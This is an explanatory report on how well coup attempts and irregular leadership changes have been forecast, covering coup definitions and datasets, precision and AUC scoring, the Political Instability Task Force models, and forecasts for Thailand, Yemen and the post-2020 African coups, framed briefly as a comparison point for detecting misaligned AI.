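# How Well Coups and Power Grabs Have Been Foreseen, and What That Says About Detecting Hidden AI Misalignment

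## What counts as a coup, and what counts as seeing one coming

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by people inside a state, most often its army officers, to remove the person who governs it. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which later forecasters have used to build their models, counts 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded. More than two thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and had become much rarer by the 2010s. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017), a post by political scientists who forecast coups, reports two to four attempts a year over the preceding fifteen years and only one in 2016, in Turkey.

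Coup plotters have strong reasons to hide their plans, and many people try to detect them. Political scientists build statistical models to predict where the next attempt will happen, foreign intelligence services try to warn their own governments, and rulers who fear losing power spy on their own officers. To judge how well any of them have done, we must first decide which events count as coups and what kind of advance knowledge counts as foresight. Scholars have settled neither question, and the answers greatly affect how successful these efforts appear.

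### Attempts, plots and self-coups

*A Coup At the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "coup d'état" to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 applied it to bold and unlawful acts by princes, supposedly for the common good. After the French Revolution, writers also began to use it for moves against rulers. During the Cold War, when soldiers were toppling governments across Africa, Asia and Latin America, many scholars narrowed it to moves by the military.

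Powell and Thyne took a middle course. They define a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" effort by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to remove the sitting executive. It need not cause any deaths. The target has to be the chief executive, so when Nepalese police revolted over poor food rations without challenging the prime minister, that was a mutiny. The perpetrators have to belong to the state, but they need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led a coup attempt in 1962 that failed because he could not win over the army. Foreigners may help but not lead. Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians overthrew Mosaddeq with the CIA's support. Uganda in 1979 is excluded because the Tanzanian army drove out Idi Amin. The attempt must also be illegal, so a general who bluntly advises a prime minister to step down, as General Anupong did in Thailand in 2008, has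 not attempted a coup.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for three, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The obvious alternative is to define success as installing the government the conspirators wanted, but it is hard to know what they wanted because coup leaders almost always say they want democracy.

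For forecasting, the most important word in this definition is "overt", because it excludes coup plots that the police break up or the plotters abandon. Powell and Thyne leave plots out because large news organizations often pass over them, so nobody can list them reliably, and because governments have a motive to invent or inflate them as a pretext for emergency rule or for locking up rivals. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it remains unclear whether they would ever have acted. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 candidate events from earlier lists and threw out 167, mostly plots and rumors, because no one had openly tried to take power.

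These rules are sensible for studying coups but awkward for scoring the people who watch for them, because they leave out the plots that were stopped early. When a security service learns of a conspiracy in time, it makes arrests and the attempt never happens, so the case isn't counted. Scholars do record the attempts that go ahead because the service knew nothing about them. This is a selection effect, meaning that the cases we can count differ systematically from the ones we can't, and it makes any list of coup attempts overstate how often coups come as a surprise.

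The Center for Systemic Peace, a research group that compiles data on political violence, keeps a list that partly fixes this. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, sort events into four categories: successful coups, attempted coups that failed, coup plots, and alleged coup plots. A "coup plot" is one that officials reported thwarting. An "alleged" plot usually has less formal legal process behind it, and Marshall and Marshall warn that authorities often use such allegations to justify repressing the opposition. They count a coup as successful only if the new executive exercises effective authority for a month, while Powell and Thyne require a week.

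Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, and they think their coverage of failed attempts is good. They call their coverage of plots more questionable, though plots are the category most useful for studying warning.

Whether an event counts as a plot or an attempt can also change between versions of a dataset. The largest list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, contains 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. In one revision, the Cline Center moved the events of December 2022 in Brazil from "attempted coup" to "conspiracy". That change would have turned a correct forecast of a coup attempt in Brazil in 2022 into an incorrect one. In another revision, it added 66 events after reviewing those that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

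A self-coup, also called an auto-coup or *autogolpe*, occurs when a leader already in office unlawfully seizes extra power, for instance by disabling the legislature or the courts. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 self-coups from their candidate coups because nobody was trying to unseat the executive. Marshall and Marshall record self-coups but do not classify them as coups. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 incidents that did not fully meet his criteria. He found no consensus among scholars even about where and when self-coups had happened.

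The Cline Center does treat the self-coup, or auto-coup, as a type of coup. Its report *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) classifies the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 as an attempted auto-coup, citing evidence that President Trump was actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress. It also classifies the event as an attempted "dissident coup" by some of the groups that organized it. Powell and colleagues point out that most scholarly definitions would exclude the event because they require a move against the incumbent. Forecasts of coup attempts therefore usually do not cover power grabs by the person already in charge.

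The category of irregular leadership change overlaps with that of coups. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) defines it as any entry into or exit from power that breaks the state's own rules or conventions, whatever the means. It includes coups, mass protests, rebellions and assassinations, but only if the leader leaves power, so failed coups don't count. Of the 16 coups the paper considers between March 2001 and December 2013, 15 were also irregular leadership changes. The exception was Togo in 2005, where the military installed the dead president's son. But classic military coups made up only 35% of the irregular changes, and mass protests made up another 38%.

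Two forecasters can therefore report hit rates that measure different things. The fall of Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, in February 2014 was an irregular leadership change by any reading. Powell and Thyne's data list it as a coup, but Predictive Heuristics described it as more like a successful mass protest.

### Where, when and who

Warning of a coup can mean identifying where one is likely, when it will come, or who is planning it. Being good at one of these does not make a forecaster good at the others.

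The easiest thing to foresee about a coup is where it might happen. As Beger and colleagues remark, no sensible person would expect a military coup in Sweden, while one in Egypt might not surprise them. Sweden is a wealthy, established democracy, and Egypt is an autocracy with a politically active army. Conditions like these change slowly, so they help distinguish countries by risk but help little in predicting when a coup will happen. A structural warning is a judgment that a country is at raised risk over months or years, without a date or any names.

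Timing depends more on triggers such as a lost war, an economic shock, or an open quarrel between the army and the government. Beger and colleagues built this division into their model, which separately estimates whether a country is at risk and how long it will be until the next event. Its timing was still imprecise. At one setting, the model flagged 81 country-months (one country in one month) between 2001 and 2014, and only 4 of them contained an irregular leadership change. Another 38 fell within six months of one. Widening the window from one month to six turns those 38 from false alarms into hits, which raises precision (the share of alarms that proved right) from about 5% to 52% without any change in the model.

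Two forecasts ranked Thailand near the top before the army took power there in May 2014, but neither showed which week the coup would happen. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) notes that Thailand was fourth on the group's list of irregular changes for April to September 2014. It was tenth on that year's coup forecast by Jay Ulfelder, a political scientist who published such lists annually. A high rank also doesn't mean a country is certain to have a coup. As Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* explains, ten countries with a 10% risk each should produce one attempt between them, on average.

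A tactical warning is information that a particular group is about to act, and a government needs one to stop the plotters. Governments can't identify plotters from infant mortality rates and records of past coups. For that they need an informant, an intercepted call or a careless conspirator.

The people who issue these warnings differ widely in how close they are to the plot. Statistical forecasters are the farthest away, along with crowd forecasters, who pool the probability estimates of many people. Both work mainly from public information and can say where a coup might happen, and sometimes roughly when. They are especially useful here because they publish numbers in advance, which anyone can check afterward.

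Foreign intelligence services can also draw on diplomats' reports, paid sources and intercepted communications, which can even reveal the names of plotters. But a service must divide its attention between a possible coup abroad and everything else it watches, and outsiders may wait decades to learn what it reported.

The threatened government's own security services are the closest observers. They can follow officers and act on what they find. Unlike other observers, though, they may include some of the plotters, because Powell and Thyne define a coup as coming from within the state apparatus. Governments also sometimes announce plots that never existed, so a government's claim to have foreseen a coup needs independent support.

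### Scoring a forecast

The standard measures of accuracy are simple ratios, but for rare events they can give very different impressions of the same forecast.

Suppose that 12 out of 1,000 country-years, or about six years of watching 160 countries, contain a coup attempt. The base rate, meaning how often the event happens in the whole population watched, is then 1.2%. That is realistic, because Predictive Heuristics had the same rate in its test data for 2010 to 2019. Suppose also that a model ranks all 1,000 country-years by risk, the forecaster raises an alarm for the top fifth, and that fifth contains 80% of the attempts.

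The 80% is a forecast Ulfelder made before the results for 2014 were in. The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014), a blog post on his 2014 list, quotes him as expecting nearly 80% of the countries with coup attempts that year to fall in the top fifth. He based this on cross-validation, which means fitting a model to one part of the historical record and checking it against the rest.

Eighty percent of 12 is 9.6, so call it 10. The forecast then looks like this:

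| | Coup attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 798 | 800 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

Three ratios come straight out of the table:

- Recall is the share of attempts that the model had flagged: 10 / 12, or about 83% (80% before rounding).
- Precision is the share of flagged cases in which an attempt then happened: 10 / 200, or 5%.
- The false positive rate is the share of quiet country-years that the model flagged anyway: 190 / 988, or about 19%.

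So a forecaster who says the model flagged 80% of coups and a critic who says 95% of its alarms were false can both be right about the same forecast. Recall divides the hits by the number of coups, here 12, and precision divides them by the number of alarms, here 200. Even a perfect ranking would barely have raised precision, since 12 hits in 200 alarms is only 6%.

A forecaster who picked 200 country-years at random would catch two or three attempts, for a precision of 1.2%. The 5% precision in the example is about four times as high. The flagged cases were also twenty times as likely to have an attempt as the unflagged ones, where only 2 in 800 had one. That is useful to a foreign ministry deciding which embassies should review their evacuation plans, but close to useless to a president deciding whether to arrest his generals now.

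Accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, is misleading here. The model in the example makes 808 correct calls out of 1,000, or 81%. A forecaster who always answers "no coup" scores 98.8% but never predicts a coup. Beger and colleagues discuss this as the accuracy paradox, and it is why a claim of 95% accuracy in coup forecasting means very little.

The forecaster also chooses the threshold for flagging a case. In one test, Beger and colleagues' model identified 3 of 11 irregular leadership changes and raised 39 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it identified 9 but raised 929 false alarms.

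Researchers therefore also use summaries that do not depend on one threshold. The more common one is AUC-ROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. We can calculate it for the example by assuming that the model only sorts cases into flagged and unflagged, and that a coin toss breaks ties. If we draw one country-year with an attempt and one without, the chance that the model flagged only the one with the attempt is 10/12 × 798/988, or about 0.67. The two land in the same group about 29% of the time, and the coin toss ranks half of those pairs correctly, which adds roughly 0.15 for a total of 0.82.

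Real models do about this well, but AUC-ROC makes forecasts of rare events look better than they are. It measures false alarms against the huge number of quiet country-years, so 190 out of 988 does not look like many. AUC-PR, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, measures them against the hits instead. Random guessing would give an AUC-PR equal to the base rate, which here is 0.012. Either measure is misleading on its own. For its 2010 to 2019 test forecasts of coup attempts, Predictive Heuristics reported an AUC-ROC of 0.81 and an AUC-PR of 0.047, which is about four times the score for guessing but far below the maximum of 1.

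All of this depends on being able to fill in the table. Anyone can do that for published forecasts, but almost nobody can for intelligence services, because precision requires a count of every warning a service gave, including those about coups that never came, and services seldom release their warnings. The available evidence is about who warned whom before a particular coup, how long beforehand, and how specifically. It helps in assessing recall, one case at a time, but is almost no help in estimating the rate of false alarms.

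Some arguments about which AI risks to prioritize assume that power grabs by humans are easier to notice than misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. We can test the human side of that comparison by checking how often people noticed past power grabs in time, and whether they knew the place, the date or the plotters.

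## The Political Instability Task Force's models

The CIA funded the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers, to forecast serious political upheavals around the world. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes one of the group's models, which later forecasters adapted and re-tested. Six of the eight authors were academics, and two worked for the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. The authors included Ulfelder, the task force's research director, and Monty Marshall, who also helped compile the Center for Systemic Peace's list of coups. Despite the CIA's funding, they took their data from open sources, so their results give a fair idea of how much outsiders can foresee without secret information.

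### What the 2010 model predicts

Goldstone and colleagues define instability as civil wars, mass killings and adverse regime changes. A civil war must kill at least 1,000 people in total, at a rate of at least 100 a year. The mass killings are genocides and politicides, which are campaigns to destroy an ethnic or a political group. An adverse regime change is a sudden collapse of a state's central institutions, or their replacement by a more radical or less democratic regime. Most of these changes are abrupt shifts toward dictatorship, measured as a drop of six or more points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy.

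The model predicts all of these together, so it is only partly a test of coup forecasting. A coup counts only if it sets off one of them. A military takeover of an elected government usually counts, even if it is bloodless, but one general overthrowing another usually doesn't, because the country remains an autocracy. A failed coup does not appear in the data unless a war or a crackdown follows. The 1974 coup that overthrew Portugal's dictatorship is also missing, because the researchers left out peaceful transitions to democracy. If a country is already in turmoil, further upheavals count as part of the same episode. Sierra Leone has a single episode from 1991 to 2002, so the ouster of President Kabbah in 1997 is not a separate event to forecast.

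Of the 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, 44 were adverse regime changes alone, 25 were civil wars alone, one was a politicide alone, and 71 were combinations. Even the 44 are not all coups, since an elected president who dismantles his own democracy also moves his country down the Polity scale. A later paper, *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019), predicts adverse regime transitions separately and puts their chance of happening over any two-year period at roughly 4%. But two of its prominent examples are Hungary and Poland, where elected governments weakened democracy without a coup.

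### How the model works

Upheavals began in only 1.9% of the roughly 7,500 country-years that Goldstone and colleagues studied. The team therefore borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers studying a rare disease compare each patient with a few similar people who don't have it.

For each onset of instability, the task force randomly picked three stable countries from the same region in the same year. If a country in sub-Saharan Africa became unstable in 1969, for example, they chose three others in sub-Saharan Africa that had no instability from 1965 to 1971. They then compared the four using data from 1967, two years before the onset. After they dropped the onsets that lacked reliable data from two years earlier, they had 117 onsets and 351 controls. Without the matching, a model could have scored well just by separating Africa from Western Europe.

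They fitted the model with conditional logistic regression, which compares countries only within their matched group. Each country gets a score, *s*, the sum of its risk factors after multiplying each by a weight. Given that exactly one of four matched countries became unstable, the model's probability that it was country 1 is

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄)

and the regression finds the weights that make the onsets that really happened as probable as possible.

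The researchers tried many variables and kept four. By far the most powerful was the type of regime, which they sorted into five categories by how a country chooses its chief executive and how freely people can take part in politics. Full autocracies, such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia, have neither real competition for power nor open participation. Full democracies, such as Costa Rica, have both. Partial autocracies have one without the other, or have both in a weak form. Singapore, for example, held competitive elections but tightly controlled participation, while Jordan allowed participation but did not elect its chief executive. Partial democracies elect their leaders competitively, but their elections aren't fully free or their political institutions aren't well established.

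Goldstone and colleagues further divide partial democracies by whether they suffer from factionalism, which they describe as polarized, winner-take-all competition between blocs pursuing narrow interests. One of their examples is Thailand before its 2006 coup.

The other three variables are infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority. The table gives each factor's odds ratio, which is the number by which the factor multiplies the odds of an onset two years later. The odds ratios for regime types are relative to full autocracy, and an asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

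| Risk factor | All onsets | Adverse regime changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 17 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 37 | 157 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 13 |
| Full democracy | 2.7* | 3.5* |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile against 25th) | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Conflict in four or more neighbors | 22 | 1.1* |
| State-led discrimination | 1.9 | 0.6* |

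For example, suppose four matched countries are alike except that one is a partial democracy with factionalism and the other three are full autocracies. The formula gives the partial democracy a 37 in 40 chance (about 92%) of being the one that became unstable.

In the right-hand column, which is the closest to coups, regime type is the main predictor. Discrimination did not matter, and neighboring conflict mattered in only two of the three control samples. The figure of 157 is very uncertain, though. It comes from only 49 onsets, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 to 1,164.

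The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Polity's coders partly base their judgment of factionalism on low-level political violence, such as the intimidation of voters. If so, the model would be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of violence and protest to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which suggests that the effect doesn't just reflect unrest that has already begun.

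When the researchers set the threshold so that the model misclassified onsets and controls at about the same rate, it classified 80.3% of onsets and 81.8% of controls correctly. For adverse regime changes alone, both figures were 87.8%. The researchers had expected to need a far more complicated model, but neural networks did not do substantially better. Ethnic diversity, inflation and dependence on oil, which other scholars had linked to conflict, added nothing significant.

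Ulfelder later held a tournament of statistical techniques for forecasting political change and reached a similar conclusion. The Monkey Cage's political science blog post *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012) quotes his finding that most techniques gave much the same forecasts when given the same theory and data. They were generally good at separating high-risk cases from low-risk ones, but "none was very precise". He concluded that it is hard to forecast rare upheavals well two years ahead.

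The choice of a two-year lead made little difference to accuracy. Goldstone and colleagues found the model slightly more accurate with data from one year before the onset, and still right about 75% of the time with data from four years before. They present this as a sign of robustness, which it is, but it also means the model is little help in predicting when an upheaval will happen, because the warning looks nearly the same four years ahead as one year ahead.

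Beger has made the same complaint about structural models of civil war, which easily distinguish Denmark's risk from Mauritania's but predict poorly when a civil war will start in Mauritania.

### The test on 1995 to 2004

A matched sample is useful for finding risk factors but not for judging forecasts. In the matched data, 87% of the country-years in the top tenth by estimated risk had an onset two years later. That share is so high partly because the researchers built the sample so that a quarter of its cases were onsets. They also required every control to remain stable for four years after the year they examined, which removed many borderline countries.

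Goldstone and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic test. They imagined an analyst in 1994 who estimates the model from data up to that year, ranks every eligible country by risk, and flags the riskiest fifth. The analyst then updates the estimates each year through 2004. The test covered 1,246 country-years and excluded countries with fewer than 500,000 people, new states, and countries already in upheaval.

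There were 21 onsets in those ten years. Of these, 18 (85.7%) were in the top fifth, including 14 in the top tenth, and none were in the bottom two fifths. The analyst would also have raised 233 false alarms, so only 18 of the 251 alarms, or about 7%, would have been correct. About 11% of the country-years in the top tenth had an onset, compared with the 87% suggested by the matched sample.

A precision of 7% is still about four times the base rate of 1.7%, and the flagged cases were about 24 times as likely to have an onset as the unflagged ones. Some of the false alarms may have been right about the risk. A ruler who sees that his position is weak may buy off his generals or arrest them, and the country is then recorded as stable. The data don't show which false alarms were cases like this and which were plain errors.

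The 21 onsets were also of different kinds. Goldstone and colleagues list nine adverse regime changes, eight combinations of events and four wars. Thailand is on the list, but for an ethnic war that began in 2004.

The test was also not fully out-of-sample. The analyst in the simulation estimated the weights using only past data, but the researchers had already seen the data up to 2003 when they chose the four variables, the five regime types and the threshold of four neighbors. Those data included 17 of the 21 onsets. The team found the other four when it updated its records in 2006, and the model had put three of them in the top fifth. That is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to be conclusive.

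### How accuracy fell after 2004

Later years provided a better test of the model. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) re-examined its accuracy over time and found that it did relatively poorly after 2004.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 did not alone explain the decline. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model gives full autocracies the lowest risk of any regime type.

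Bowlsby and colleagues also looked at earlier periods and found that the model's accuracy had varied a lot over time. It peaked from 1995 to 2004, the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate the model. Some of the later drop could be due to overfitting, meaning that Goldstone and colleagues had tailored the model too closely to the data they had. But overfitting doesn't explain the peak, because they had chosen their variables using data from every decade since the 1950s, and the model fitted the earlier decades less well. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

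They found similar problems in Chenoweth and Ulfelder's model of nonviolent uprisings and in Hegre and colleagues' model of armed conflict. Chenoweth helped write both the criticism and the first of these models, so the criticism is hardly hostile.

This makes it harder to judge how foreseeable coups are, because coup forecasters also estimate their models from past decades. Those who cite a high score from a historical test are assuming that the next ten years will resemble the ones they tested on, which was not true for the 2010 model.

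### Thailand, May 2014

By 2014 the task force was also sponsoring forecasts that used monthly data. Beger and colleagues, then at Duke University, predicted irregular leadership changes in up to 168 countries for April to September 2014. Like the 2010 model, their forecast covered more than coups.

Each of the seven models is built around one explanation of why leaders fall: the leader's own characteristics, public discontent, global instability, protest, contagion from neighboring countries, internal conflict, or financial trouble. Every model multiplies two probabilities. The first is the probability that a country is at risk at all, estimated from slow-moving facts such as wealth. The second is the probability of an event in a given month if the country is at risk, estimated mostly from faster-moving data such as computer-coded news reports of protests and threats. The first probability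 is close to zero for Sweden, so a month of such reports there barely changes the forecast.

The researchers then combined the seven forecasts into a weighted average. Each model's weight depended on how accurate it had been between January 2010 and April 2012 and on how much its predictions differed from the other models'. The contagion model received 68% of the weight and the internal conflict model 29%, which left about 3% for the other five.

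One of those five, the global instability model, was a loose adaptation of the 2010 model and received 0.6%. In the monthly test data for 2012 to 2014, its AUC-ROC of 0.73 was the lowest of the seven. When Beger and colleagues grouped the same forecasts by year, the model scored 0.92. All but one of the models did better on yearly data, but few improved as much, which fits the idea that structural conditions are more useful for predicting where than when.

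Protesters in Thailand had been trying for months to bring down the government of Yingluck Shinawatra. According to Predictive Heuristics, their leaders had been appealing to the army to step in since December. On 7 May 2014 the Constitutional Court removed Yingluck from office. Beger and colleagues delivered their report to the task force the next day, with Thailand fourth on the list at about 9%. On 22 May the army chief, General Prayuth, announced on television that he had taken power.

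In a triumphant blog post the same day, the group wrote, "So much for our inability to forecast (very rare) political events". A reader replied that a 9% chance of an irregular change is also a 91% chance of none. Beger agreed but wrote that the data contained only 45 such changes in around 27,000 country-months, so "even a prediction of 0.09 is 50 times the base rate."

That comparison is wrong, because the 9% covers six months and the base rate he used covers one. The monthly base rate is

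45 / 27,000 = 0.00167, or about 0.17%.

The chance of at least one event in six months, at that rate, is

1 − (1 − 0.00167)⁶ = 0.00996, or about 1%.

So the forecast for Thailand was about 9 times the base rate (0.09 / 0.00996), not 50. Beger and colleagues used the same formula to convert their monthly forecasts to six-month forecasts, and only the comparison in the comments omits it. A version of the report compiled in 2018 ranks Thailand fifth at 6%, which would be about 6 times the base rate.

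Nine times the base rate is an achievement for a model that covers nearly the whole world, but it is still only a structural warning. The report was also delivered five weeks after the forecast window opened. According to the report, Yingluck's removal on 7 May would count as an irregular leadership change. If it does, the predicted event happened the day before the task force received the prediction. The model used no data from after March, so the forecast did not rely on hindsight, but it was of little use as a warning.

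The same reader also made the good objection that anyone who read *The Economist* could have drawn up a similar list. That is probably true for Thailand. But the model gives every country a number, including those that newspapers don't cover, so others can score all of its forecasts together.

Nobody seems to have published such a score for the rest of the top 20, but the 2018 version of the list gives the model's probabilities. They start with Ukraine at 28%, Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19%, Yemen at 10% and Egypt at 7%, and fall to 4% by the eighth country. The twenty probabilities add up to 1.17, which implies about one irregular change among these countries in six months. Thailand had one, so it would not count against the model if the other nineteen had none.

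Some of these countries still had serious trouble. Ukraine had already had its irregular change in February, when Yanukovych fled, and it elected a new president in May as planned. In Libya, fighting between militias grew so bad in July that the United States evacuated its embassy. In Yemen, Houthi rebels took the capital in September and the prime minister resigned, though President Hadi stayed in office under a power-sharing deal. The list would have been a useful guide to where trouble was coming, even though most of that trouble doesn't count as a hit.

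### Yemen, early 2015

The task force continued the forecasts. In *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, Ward and Beger (2017) report that they issued new six-month forecasts every month during 2015, each no more than two weeks into the period it covered. Early that year, the model's forecast was wrong for a country it had apparently got right before.

Yemen's President Hadi resigned in January 2015, withdrew his resignation in February and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. The forecast for January to June, made with data up to December, ranked Yemen 33rd. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* tries to explain why. The main table listed seven countries, with Burkina Faso first at 5.8%, and the forecasters expected those seven to account for about half of all irregular leadership changes. They expected a longer list, with 25 more countries,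 to account for three quarters, but Yemen missed that list by one place.

Whether this was a failure depends on how the forecasts are scored. Predictive Heuristics notes that Yemen consistently ranked around the top fifth of the 150 to 160 countries covered, which is roughly the cutoff Goldstone and colleagues used for a hit. But the published tables left Yemen out, so officials could not have learned of its ranking from them.

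The group experimented with its models to find out why Yemen had fallen from third place in the 2014 forecast. Yemen ranked high only when the group combined the 2014 version of the model, data from 2001 onward, and some suspicious figures about Yemen's ethnic politics. The dataset that recorded which ethnic groups had a share of power ended in 2010, and software had filled in the later years with estimates. These put about 20% of Yemenis in groups excluded from power, whereas the original coding had put none there.

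So Yemen's high ranking in 2014 depended partly on numbers that may have been an artifact. The forecasters do not claim to know which figure is closer to the truth, and the original coding could be wrong too, because Yemen's politics are complicated. But a reader who checked only the list against the news would have given the model full credit when the Houthis entered the capital.

The revised model did react to events. After mass protests in August 2014, Yemen rose to ninth in its forecast for September, then fell back before Hadi resigned. The Houthis took the capital that September, so even at its best the model flagged a crisis that was already in the news.

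## Model and crowd forecasts of the coups since 2020

Beger, Ward and colleagues made their forecasts for Thailand and Yemen during the quietest decade for coups since 1950. *Political Fragility*, a 2024 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, reports an average of three coup attempts a year in the 2010s, down from twelve in the 1960s. In August 2020 soldiers in Mali seized their president, and armies in several nearby countries soon moved against their governments. From the start of 2020 to early September 2023 there were 15 attempts worldwide, all but one in sub-Saharan Africa.

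### The coups since 2020

Index on Censorship's *Africa's appetite for coups grows as military leaders strengthen their grip* (2025) reports Powell and Thyne's count of 13 attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023, of which eight succeeded. Adding Mali in 2020 and Myanmar in 2021 gives the IMF's total of 15. Five later attempts also seem to fit Powell and Thyne's definition, which makes 20:

| Year | Successful | Failed |
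|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mali (August) | none |
| 2021 | Myanmar (February), Chad (April), Mali (May), Guinea (September), Sudan (October) | Niger (March), Sudan (September) |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso (January and September) | Guinea-Bissau (February), São Tomé and Príncipe (November) |
| 2023 | Niger (July), Gabon (August) | Sudan (April) |
| 2024 | none | Bolivia (June) |
| 2025 | Madagascar (October), Guinea-Bissau (November) | Benin (December) |
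| 2026 | none | Niger (August) |

The last three rows are provisional. When Powell and Thyne tentatively added the August 2026 coup attempt in Niger, they said that larger updates would soon substantially revise their data.

The table omits self-coups, such as President Saied's in Tunisia in 2021 and President Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea in December 2024. It also omits takeovers by rebels and foreign armies. Some lists include the May 2024 attack on the Congolese government, but the table omits it because Christian Malanga, who led the attack, was an exile and not part of the state apparatus.

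Of the 20 attempts, 18 were in Africa, and 12 were in just five countries (Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Niger and Sudan). Seven followed an earlier attempt in the same country since 2020. Anyone watching the countries with a recent attempt would have flagged those seven, so the other 13 are the better test of whether a model adds anything.

### Beger and Ward's forecasts for 2020

Andreas Beger and Michael Ward published coup forecasts for 2020 on their site, Predictive Heuristics. For each country, they gave separate percentage risks of a successful coup, a failed coup, and any attempt.

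They used random forests, a machine learning method that averages the results of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts past country-years into groups of similar cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the country had a coup recently or whether infant mortality is above a certain level. If 5% of the cases in a group went on to have a coup, a new case that lands in that group gets a risk of 5%. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its data, and averaging many trees reduces this problem. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the cases, with only a few randomly selected variables available at each split.

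Beger and Ward trained the forests on data from 1960 to 2018 and used figures from 2019 to estimate the risks for 2020. The data covered countries' leaders and elections, the standing of ethnic groups, the quality of democracy, infant mortality, and the spread of cell phones and the internet.

They also tested the method on 2010 to 2019, whose outcomes they already knew, and scored successful and failed coups separately as well as together:

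| Measure | All attempts | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| Base rate | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| AUC-ROC | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.800 |
| AUC-PR | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.021 |

(The successes and failures add up to 19, presumably because one country had both in the same year.)

The test covered about 150 countries a year. With an AUC-ROC of 0.810, a country about to have a coup attempt would typically have ranked below nearly 30 countries that had none.

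The AUC-PR is about six times the base rate for successful coups, but only three and a half times the base rate for failed attempts. With nine or ten cases of each, the difference could easily be chance, though successful coups may happen in more predictable places. Even the score for all attempts, 0.810, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.93 by a standard approximation.

The year 2020 was a poor test of the forecasts because Mali had the only coup, and one event is not enough to distinguish a good ranking from a lucky one. A forecaster who picked a fifth of the world's countries at random would have had a 20% chance of including Mali. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the ranking with what happened.

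Beger and Ward described their earlier forecasts, for 2017, in Good Authority. The riskiest country was Burundi, with a 12% chance of a coup attempt. Their retrospective forecast for 2016 ranked Turkey 26th out of 161 countries. They ranked the United States 103rd, at about 2%, and attributed this seemingly high figure to its infant mortality, which is worse than in other developed countries.

The 2017 forecasts added up to about five attempts worldwide. Beger and Ward thought this was probably too many, because their models were trained on decades with five to ten attempts a year, and coups had since become rarer. After 2020, the risk was that models trained on the quiet 2010s would predict too few. AUC-ROC can't reveal either error because it depends only on the order of the countries, so halving every probability would leave the score unchanged.

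### CoupCast's monthly forecasts

CoupCast estimated each national leader's risk of being overthrown in a coup each month. Curtis Bell developed it at the nonprofit One Earth Future, and Clayton Besaw and Matthew Frank later managed it.

*Predicting Regime Change*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. The team combined a random forest with a group of regression models. They trained the regressions on data from 1950 to 1974 and predicted the risks for 1975, then moved forward a year and repeated this up to the present. They estimated risk on a logarithmic scale, which makes it easier to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, and combining them gave much better results. The team had only about 600 coup events to train on, which is very few for machine learning.

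According to the article, the system predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021. These forecasts came before the events, but the article doesn't give the probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the two countries were at the top of the list or only in the upper part of it.

Mali was also an easy case, because its army had carried out a coup nine months earlier. Chad's coup was harder to predict because it followed the sudden death of President Idriss Déby, who died in April 2021 after fighting rebels at the front. The army then dissolved the government and installed his son. A model could take into account Chad's fragility and powerful army, but it could not have predicted that the president would die in battle that month. Myanmar had a successful coup the same year and Niger a failed one, but the article doesn't give CoupCast's rating for either.

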